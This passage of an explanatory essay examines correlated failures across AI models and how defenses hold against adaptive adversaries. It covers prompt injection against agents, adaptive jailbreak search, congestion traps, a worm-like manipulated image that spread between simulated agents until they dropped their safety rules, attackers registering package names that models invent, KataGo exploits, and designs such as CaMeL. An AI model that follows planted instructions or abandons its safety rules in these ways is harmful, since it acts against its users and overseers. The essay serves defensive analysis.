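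Some of this agreement may be harmless. If two of three wrong answers are obviously silly, two capable models that both fail will choose the third, even if they share no unusual flaw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Also, an exam question that several models get wrong is not by itself an exploit.

The study also simulated hiring with real resumes. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% received none. With one shared model, every firm would interview the same people and 75% would receive no interview. Some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job, and as Hedden and Raghavan point out, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number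 of people will go without one however firms rank them. The simulation is still useful evidence that the models' rankings were far from independent, though much more varied than if every firm had used the same model.

Models' forecasting errors look even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This measure exaggerates the similarity because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found none, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

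### A simulated market

Correlated errors matter more when agents affect one another through something they share, such as a price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to trade an asset in 64 scenarios. They estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how correlated the models were in the behavior this response did not explain. Pairs of models that were more capable, as measured by general tests, were more correlated. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

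This is decent evidence about capability but weak evidence about developers, because at most four of the 21 pairs formed from the seven models could have shared a developer. Each model appeared in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the significance of the results. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-5 Nano.

The study also estimates how much of this shared behavior variety can remove. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behavior and ρ is the average correlation between models, then the average of N models has variance

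(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues put the variance at 0.021 for one model and the second term at 0.010. Two models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.016 and five to 0.012, but no number of models would reduce it below 0.010.

To test how correlated behavior affects a market, the researchers simulated trading in one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside *noise traders*, which buy and sell at random. As the copies' share of the market rose from zero to 100%, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments in each round, claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. With these comments, the pricing error grew as the copies' share rose. When copies made up the whole market,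 the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

In this simulation, harm grew with the share of agents running one model. But every agent read the same false comments, and Ross and colleagues did not test a market with several models. They therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared information. The comments also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, which makes them closer to planted instructions than to a trick that exploits a bias. A real market would also contain traders who could profit by correcting the mistake.

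### Attacks on agents as a group

An adversary may be able to do damage by getting many agents to make the same individually sensible choice together. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify ways to mislead agents through the material they read, and one of their six classes covers attacks on many agents at once. In one such attack, the *congestion trap*, an adversary advertises something scarce and desirable, such as an empty road or a cheap stock, and similar agents all rush to it.

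A congestion trap relies on agents failing to spread out. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models can do this. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. One group simply had to give a valid answer, a second tried to match another player, and a third tried to differ from another player. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer:

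| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14 | 58 | 37 |
| Match the other player | 31 | 72 | 53 |
| Differ from the other player | 4 | 27 | 9 |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first row *primary monoculture*, because it appears when agents gain nothing by agreeing. *Strategic monoculture* is similarity that agents adjust to suit their incentives. The other two rows show that the models did this, though they were far better than people at making the same choice as each other and far worse at making different choices.

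Two copies that receive the same instructions and never choose at random will always pick the same answer. An agent that chooses at random among n answers will differ from the other player with probability 1 − 1/n, whatever the other player does. With 20 answers, that is 95%. Making the models' output more random reduced collisions, but people still did better at every setting the researchers tried. Collision rates also varied widely between models, with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1 and 93% for copies of Gemma 3 27B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit them.

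Franklin and colleagues also describe *cascades*, in which one agent's reaction triggers the next agent's. Their example is the flash crash of May 2010, when a single large automated sell order led high-speed trading programs to sell to one another and then withdraw. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The programs belonged to many firms and were not copies of one system, so the crash is better evidence for the danger of reacting to the same prices than of running the same model.

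An exploit can also spread from agent to agent, as a computer worm does. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put a manipulated image into one agent's memory, and the image passed between agents until almost all the agents in a large simulated population had stopped following their safety rules. Such an infection spreads only if the next agent has the same weakness, so it resembles what Geer and colleagues feared for computers running Windows.

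Franklin and colleagues describe this class of attack as more theoretical than the others. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin later wrote that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. These claims are compatible, because a demonstration on simulated agents shows that an attack is possible, but not how well it would work on millions of real ones.

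### Whether more suppliers help

Using different models can reduce correlated failures. Ross and colleagues argue that using more models from more companies does not address the main cause of these failures, but this goes too far as general advice. Different models did much better than copies of one model in both the hiring simulation and the coordination games, where collisions fell from 27% to 9%. Among the models Chang and colleagues tested, those from separate training runs were also much less likely to share a most effective jailbreak method than those with the same base.

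The supplier's name is a poor guide to how much variety a buyer gets, though. Among the Helm models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Buying both would have added almost no variety. Distillation can create a similar overlap that buyers cannot see. A company could find out more by running its candidate models on its own tasks and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

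Using more varied models may also reduce accuracy. In the hiring simulation, firms were best at hiring the strongest applicants when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models were more correlated than randomly selected ones.

Using a variety of models does not protect agents that all read the same false report. Ross and colleagues divide an agent's leftover behavior into a part that comes from its model family, a part that comes from circumstances every agent shares, and a part of its own. If these account for 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance, the correlation is 0.7 between copies of one model and 0.3 between models from different families. Adding suppliers cannot lower the correlation below 0.3, because that part comes from the shared circumstances.

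Using agents from more suppliers can add risk when one compromised agent is enough to do serious damage, for example because every agent in a company can read the same customer records. An attacker can then look for the weakest system, as Fred Schneider warned about trust attacks. Variety makes it much less likely that all the agents fail together, but more likely that at least one fails.

### Cases outside the laboratory

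The best-documented real case involves software packages that language models invent. Programmers install code by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code there. In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and collected 205,474 invented names. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. But 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so an attacker who registered one of those would normally reach only that model's users.

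*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Counting distinct names greatly understates the overlap available to an attacker, who would choose the names that come up most often.

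With this exploit too, a single discovery could reach many victims for little money. Churilov estimates that collecting the names would cost an attacker about $1,160, and registering them is free. The registries block some names, such as four of the 16 shared npm names, which belong to a space reserved for one organization. Outsiders could register the other 12. A coding agent that checks whether a package exists before installing it would catch an invented name only if no attacker had registered it yet.

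Models from the same company did not necessarily make the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shared 18% of their combined invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%.

Attackers have made some use of this opportunity. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past, though the attackers may have chosen those names for other reasons. People registered about 1% of the names shared by all five models (1 of 104) and about 1% of the rest (24 of 2,178), but these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Churilov did not measure how many people installed the malicious packages. The study therefore shows that one registration could reach users of all five models, but not that wider use has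 led to more harm.

Self-driving cars provide a cruder example. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis from both Cruise and Waymo by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Anyone who learned the trick could copy it, but someone had to place a cone on each car, so the disruption depended more on the number of protesters than on the number of cars.

Exploits on web pages have no such limit, because a single page can reach every agent that visits it. PYMNTS reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks have found malicious websites that already contain hidden instructions for agents. Neither that report nor the studies of invented packages give the number of victims. Outside simulations, no one has directly measured whether harm grows with the number of copies in use.

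## Which defenses hold against an adversary that adapts

Judging a defense requires testing it against both the known exploit and an adversary that searches for new exploits specific to that defense. The evidence is most complete for Go, because researchers have repeatedly defended a Go program and then trained new adversaries against the defended version.

### A passing rule and hand-made positions

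The simplest defense in Go is the hand-written rule against passing too early. It lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if it never played there again. The rule stopped the passing adversary in all 1,000 games, but the next adversary that Wang and colleagues trained found the cyclic exploit. They confirmed that none of the new adversary's wins came from the passing trick.

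The rule held because it removes the losing move from KataGo's options, however the network evaluates the position. But such a rule needs an exact definition of when a move is safe, which is easy to write for passing and much harder for a fight over a loop of stones.

KataGo's developers therefore turned to *adversarial training*, which means adding examples of attacks to a system's training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions with the cyclic exploit already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of loop. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by using loops.

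Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later KataGo networks. They started one adversary from an early stage of its training, before it had discovered loops, to encourage it to explore. It found the *gift attack*, in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, but the adversary still won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

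In February 2024, David Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic adversary to KataGo's training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used larger, longer loops. It won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. At 4,096 visits, the three cyclic adversaries compare as follows:

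| KataGo network | Time spent training on loops | Extra GPU-days to train the adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 12 months | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 293 | 75% |

The last two adversaries started from the one in the top row, so they inherited its skill. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary took so long partly because of bad luck. The figures therefore do not prove that KataGo was becoming easier to exploit, but they also give no sign that a year of further training had made it harder to exploit, at least for an adversary with a good starting point.

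### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also tried *iterated adversarial training*, hoping that after enough rounds no attacks would be left. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest self-play. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

After each round of defense, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier adversaries. But the ninth-round adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

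That adversary had learned from a long series of earlier versions of the defended program, which a real attacker might not have. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version. One won 81% of its games at 512 visits and the other 91%, but at 4,096 visits they won 4% and 5%. The combination of training and search was a good defense against these two attackers but not a general one, since the ninth-round adversary still won often at far more visits.

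All the successful adversaries in this experiment used loops, though the groups differed in size and shape. A human who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, because the defense is to capture the group inside the loop before the loop is in danger. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular loops without learning this general idea.

### What each side spends

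Over the nine rounds, training the defenses took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Patching an exploit therefore takes relatively little compute once someone has found it, but a defender who wants to patch weaknesses before anyone uses them also needs the compute to find them. The defender must also keep searching, while an attacker can stop after one success.

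Attacks still took much less compute than the defended program. The ninth-round adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, or 26% of the compute spent on the defended program. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, or 5%. The original cyclic adversary took less than a third of the ninth-round adversary's compute and did better even against far more search. Iterated training therefore increased the compute needed for a strong attack and made it less successful, but not enough to make such attacks impractical.

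Adversarial training also made KataGo a weaker player. The undefended version won 66% of games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. KataGo's developers train on far fewer adversarial games to preserve its ordinary strength.

Wang and colleagues thought much more adversarial training could plausibly make KataGo take too much compute to exploit, because retraining their adversary had taken more compute per point of win rate than attacking the undefended program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the space of possible attacks, if researchers can find them faster. Wu is more doubtful, saying in the Go Magic interview that adding examples still leaves "needle-in-a-haystack weaknesses". The later results fit his view better, although they all predate KataGo's 2026 networks.

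### Longer reasoning

Language models have a rough counterpart to search, since they can reason for longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally became more robust as they spent more time thinking. They also tested an attack meant to make a model think less, which substantially reduced o1-mini's reasoning and made it more vulnerable. The larger o1-preview resisted the attack much better. Providers can at least monitor for this attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

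In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Tong Wu and colleagues found that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the reasoning stays hidden. If the adversary can read the reasoning, more of it makes a model less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more chances to include something harmful. If each step has an independent 1% chance of including something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after 100. Hiding the reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem, because some adversaries can extract the reasoning, and models that use tools while they reason can remain vulnerable.

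*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust consistently gained the most, and model size did not explain the difference. The same pattern appears in Go, where extra search only slowly improved KataGo's handling of loops, which were rare in its training. Longer reasoning may therefore help least against an adversary who looks for inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

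### Trained resistance and developers' figures

Developers also train language models on attacks, and this works well against attacks that stay the same. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed. But the strongest automated search, which adjusted its attempts based on the model's responses, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

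*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses and found that adaptive attacks got past all of them. Some of these defenses had stopped up to 99% of fixed attacks.

Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection. Developers' own figures show large improvements during 2026, but the results depend on how persistent the attacker is and where the agent works. In Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

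If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached about 79%. It took 200, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. An adversary who can choose the situation will prefer the easy ones, so an average success rate understates the risk.

Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is progress, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

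OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly in the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

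Progress has been uneven across models, however. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards have become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

A fair comparison between developers would test every defense against an equally strong attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) is a step in this direction. It compares an attacker who knows nothing about the defense with one who gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. It also tests pages optimized against other agents. According to the paper, such testing of web agents has so far been limited in scope.

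These tests also leave out much of what a seller could exploit, because they measure only whether an agent follows planted instructions or helps with a harmful request. An agent could score perfectly and still pay 13% more for headphones because they were described as popular.

### Filters and checks in code

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs, so it can work even when the model itself is vulnerable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. According to The Decoder, the company says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests. That is good evidence against the most valuable kind of exploit, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones.

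Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch ordinary users' harmless requests, although they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company kept the basic arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but the widely available one has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

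An output filter can be stricter if ordinary code can recognize the harm. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive setups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to make models reveal secrets the researchers gave them. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a program that checked each response before the user could see it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

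*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Defenses tend to last if they rely on something an adversary cannot easily change, such as where text came from. A detector that looks for suspicious wording is easier to evade because the adversary can try different words. The passing rule in Go and the check for secrets both fit this account, since neither depends on recognizing a particular attack.

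Shopping agents could use similar checks. A few lines of code that added up the prices, shipping and tax would catch the 20% overcharge that GPT-5.1 always missed. Persuasive text on the page would not affect this check, but code like this can't decide whether a product is a good choice.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some designs assume that an adversary will sometimes mislead the model, and restrict what happens next. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's note:

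1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the note, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the note and returns the address. It cannot use any tools, so if the note contains instructions to send other files as well, the model has no way to carry them out.
3. The program that runs the plan labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
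4. Before sending the report, this program checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids sending reports to an address from an untrusted note, it blocks the message.

The planted text can therefore change a value in the plan, such as the address, but can't add a step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents, where planted text can reach several agents through their tools. Each agent treats that text as untrusted, which should make it harder for an attack to spread.

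This protection is stronger than training because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. But it does depend on someone writing a policy that blocks harmful actions without blocking useful ones.

CaMeL also gives little protection against a biased choice. If a user asks for the best toaster under $50, the quarantined model might compare the product pages and pick one. A false popularity claim could change its pick, and the purchase would still pass every check because the product is a toaster and costs less than $50. The design does limit the user's loss to $50.

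Other restrictions rely on the user. In February 2026, OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label to ChatGPT that warns people before potentially dangerous actions such as opening external links, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Warnings are easy to add, but they work only if people read them, and people often use agents to avoid having to watch that closely.

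### Training against many opponents

The defenses in Go mostly taught KataGo to beat one adversary at a time. *Population training* would instead expose it to many strategies at once. One version, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one to do well against a mixture of the others. This could reveal mistakes that self-play leaves uncorrected, since a varied population might include a player that fights for the group inside the loop.

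Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both recommend trying such methods, but neither group tested them on Go. Results in other games are encouraging. DeepMind used a population of opponents to train AlphaStar, which reached the level of the best human players in the video game StarCraft II. DeepNash, which uses a different method to approach unexploitable play, mastered Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. However, high skill doesn't prove that a system is hard to exploit, since KataGo is highly skilled and still exploitable.

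Nine rounds of iterated training already produced a small population of adversaries, and training against them was not enough. Each adversary started from the previous one, so they may have been too similar for a fair test. A larger and more varied population would need more compute, and finding attacks already took the most compute.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest defenses that keep updating the program while an adversary tries to exploit it. In theory, this can limit the adversary's gains, as it does for learners with no swap regret, but a program that learns from its opponents may also learn something harmful.

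### Training models that fail separately

Using several models can also be a defense if they rarely fail together. An operator could ask them all the same question and stop whenever they disagree, so an exploit would have to fool all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists disagreement between models among the signals that an adversary cannot easily control. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

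In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask to what extent models trained on one dataset can fail independently when making yes-or-no decisions. For a given input, let q be the chance that a model trained on a randomly drawn dataset gives the wrong answer. If k models are each trained on a separately drawn dataset, the chance that they are all wrong is qᵏ. With q = 5% and three models, that is 0.0125%.

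With only one dataset, developers can run the same learning method k times using fresh random numbers. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under the following assumptions:

- The answer to x is one of two labels, and q is below ½.
- The learning method is *pointwise replicable*. If it trains on two datasets from the same source using the same random numbers, it gives the same answer to x with probability at least 1 − ρ.
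- Each of the k runs uses its own independent random numbers.

Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

chance that all k models are wrong about x ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

The proof separates luck in the random numbers from luck in the data:

1. For each set of random numbers, find the answer to x that the method gives on most datasets. Call this its usual answer.
2. If the usual answer is wrong, the method errs on at least half of all datasets with those random numbers. Since the average error is q, this can be true of at most a fraction 2q of the possible random numbers.
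3. Replicability means that departures from the usual answer are rare, at most a fraction ρ on average. Datasets on which more than √ρ of the random numbers give an unusual answer therefore have a total probability of at most √ρ.
4. On any other dataset, a fresh run is wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ. The k runs are independent once the dataset is fixed, so the chance that all are wrong is at most this number to the power k.

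Suppose q is 5%, ρ is 0.0001 and there are three models. On at least 99% of datasets, the chance that all three are wrong is at most 0.11³, or about 0.13%. The theorem gives no bound for the remaining 1%, so the overall bound is about 1.1%. This is below 5% but far above the 0.0125% that separate datasets would give.

A pointwise replicable method also needs far more data than ordinary learning. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which in this example means tens of millions of times as much. Three separate datasets would take only three times as much. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to split their data among the models unless they need replicability for another reason.

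Fresh random numbers also can't replace missing information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a bank's models would reject unless their training data included an example. A dataset of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may make the same mistake. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. Cohen and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid the need for more data in cases like this, and KataGo's trouble with loops looks similar.

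The theorem concerns an input chosen in advance, but an adversary can search for inputs on which q is high. If a method has an error rate of at most 1% with probability 99%, q can still be ½ or more on up to 4% of inputs, and an adversary would look for those inputs. The theorem is useful for designing systems whose errors don't coincide when they arise without an attack, but it does not show that a group of such systems would resist exploitation.

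In the experiments with 150 small language models, separately trained models still shared most of their vulnerability to jailbreaks, so one exploit may work on several models.

### Random choice

An operator could also choose a model at random for each request. With ten models whose weaknesses were unrelated, an exploit that always worked on one of them would succeed one time in ten. Random choice helps if a failed attempt uses up the adversary's resources or leads to detection. If the adversary can try again without consequence, it only delays the exploit.

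Randomness works better when it removes the feature that the adversary controls. An agent that shuffled a list of products before comparing them could keep a strong preference for the top row without any seller profiting from it. This should hold even if the adversary knows about the shuffling, as long as the random numbers stay secret. Shuffling would not protect against popularity claims, which stay with the product wherever it appears.

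### Fast patching or variety

Using one system everywhere makes patches easier to deliver. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes how OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent in its own tests, then updated the agent with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. If users were spread across ten companies' agents, protecting them all would depend on each company doing the same.

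The number of victims depends on how many people an exploit harms each day and how long it lasts. Suppose an exploit against a shared system harms 1,000 people a day and the developer fixes it in three days, for a total of 3,000 victims. If the same people were split equally among ten unrelated systems, an exploit against one of them would harm 100 people a day, but the total would still reach 3,000 if a smaller company took 30 days to fix it. In this example, ten systems are better only if patches take less than ten times as long, and splitting users up helps less if adversaries find exploits against several systems at once.

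Patching helps less when the harm is sudden. An exploit that emptied every account it reached within an hour would do its damage before any developer could respond. Variety among agents would limit the number of accounts it reached, and a restriction on payments would limit the loss from each. Central patching works better against a slow, visible problem, such as a seller gaming product descriptions, because the developer has time to notice it.

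Fast patching has had mixed results in Go. Wu removed two known exploits within about three months by adding to the training data, and the defensive training took little compute. But a new exploit followed each patch, and downloaded copies of KataGo keep their old weaknesses until users update them. A patch can also change other behavior, as when updates to shopping models reversed their preferences about position. Fast patching therefore works best alongside limits on what an agent can do, since those limits still apply while the next exploit is undiscovered.

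The table compares the results for each defense:

| Defense | Known exploit | New exploit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing rule in Go | Adversary won none of 1,000 games | Cyclic adversary won 95.7% at 4,096 visits | Slightly weaker play |
| Training on hand-made Go positions | Gift attack fell from 91% to 0% | New cyclic adversary won 56% at 65,536 visits | Under 1% of training games, and work to collect positions |
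| Nine rounds of iterated training | KataGo won over 95% of games at 256 visits | Adversaries won 42% at 65,536 visits and 81% at 512 | Expensive search for attacks, and weaker play |
| Longer reasoning | Generally improves resistance | Can backfire if the adversary reads the reasoning | More time and compute per answer |
| Training language models on attacks | Fixed disguises almost always fail | Adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 | Retraining as new attacks appear |
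| Input filters | No separate figure | No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours | Some harmless requests blocked |
| Output check for secrets | No leaks | No leaks in 15,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker | Works only if code can recognize the harm |
| CaMeL | Stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks | Planted text cannot add actions but can still bias a permitted choice | Someone must write suitable policies |
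| Population training | Untested on KataGo | Untested on KataGo | More compute than self-play |
| Separately trained models | May reach fewer users | Adversary may need several exploits | More data or lower accuracy, and more systems to patch |
| Fast central patching | Can remove it for all users | No protection until someone finds it | Constant testing, and possible changes in other behavior |
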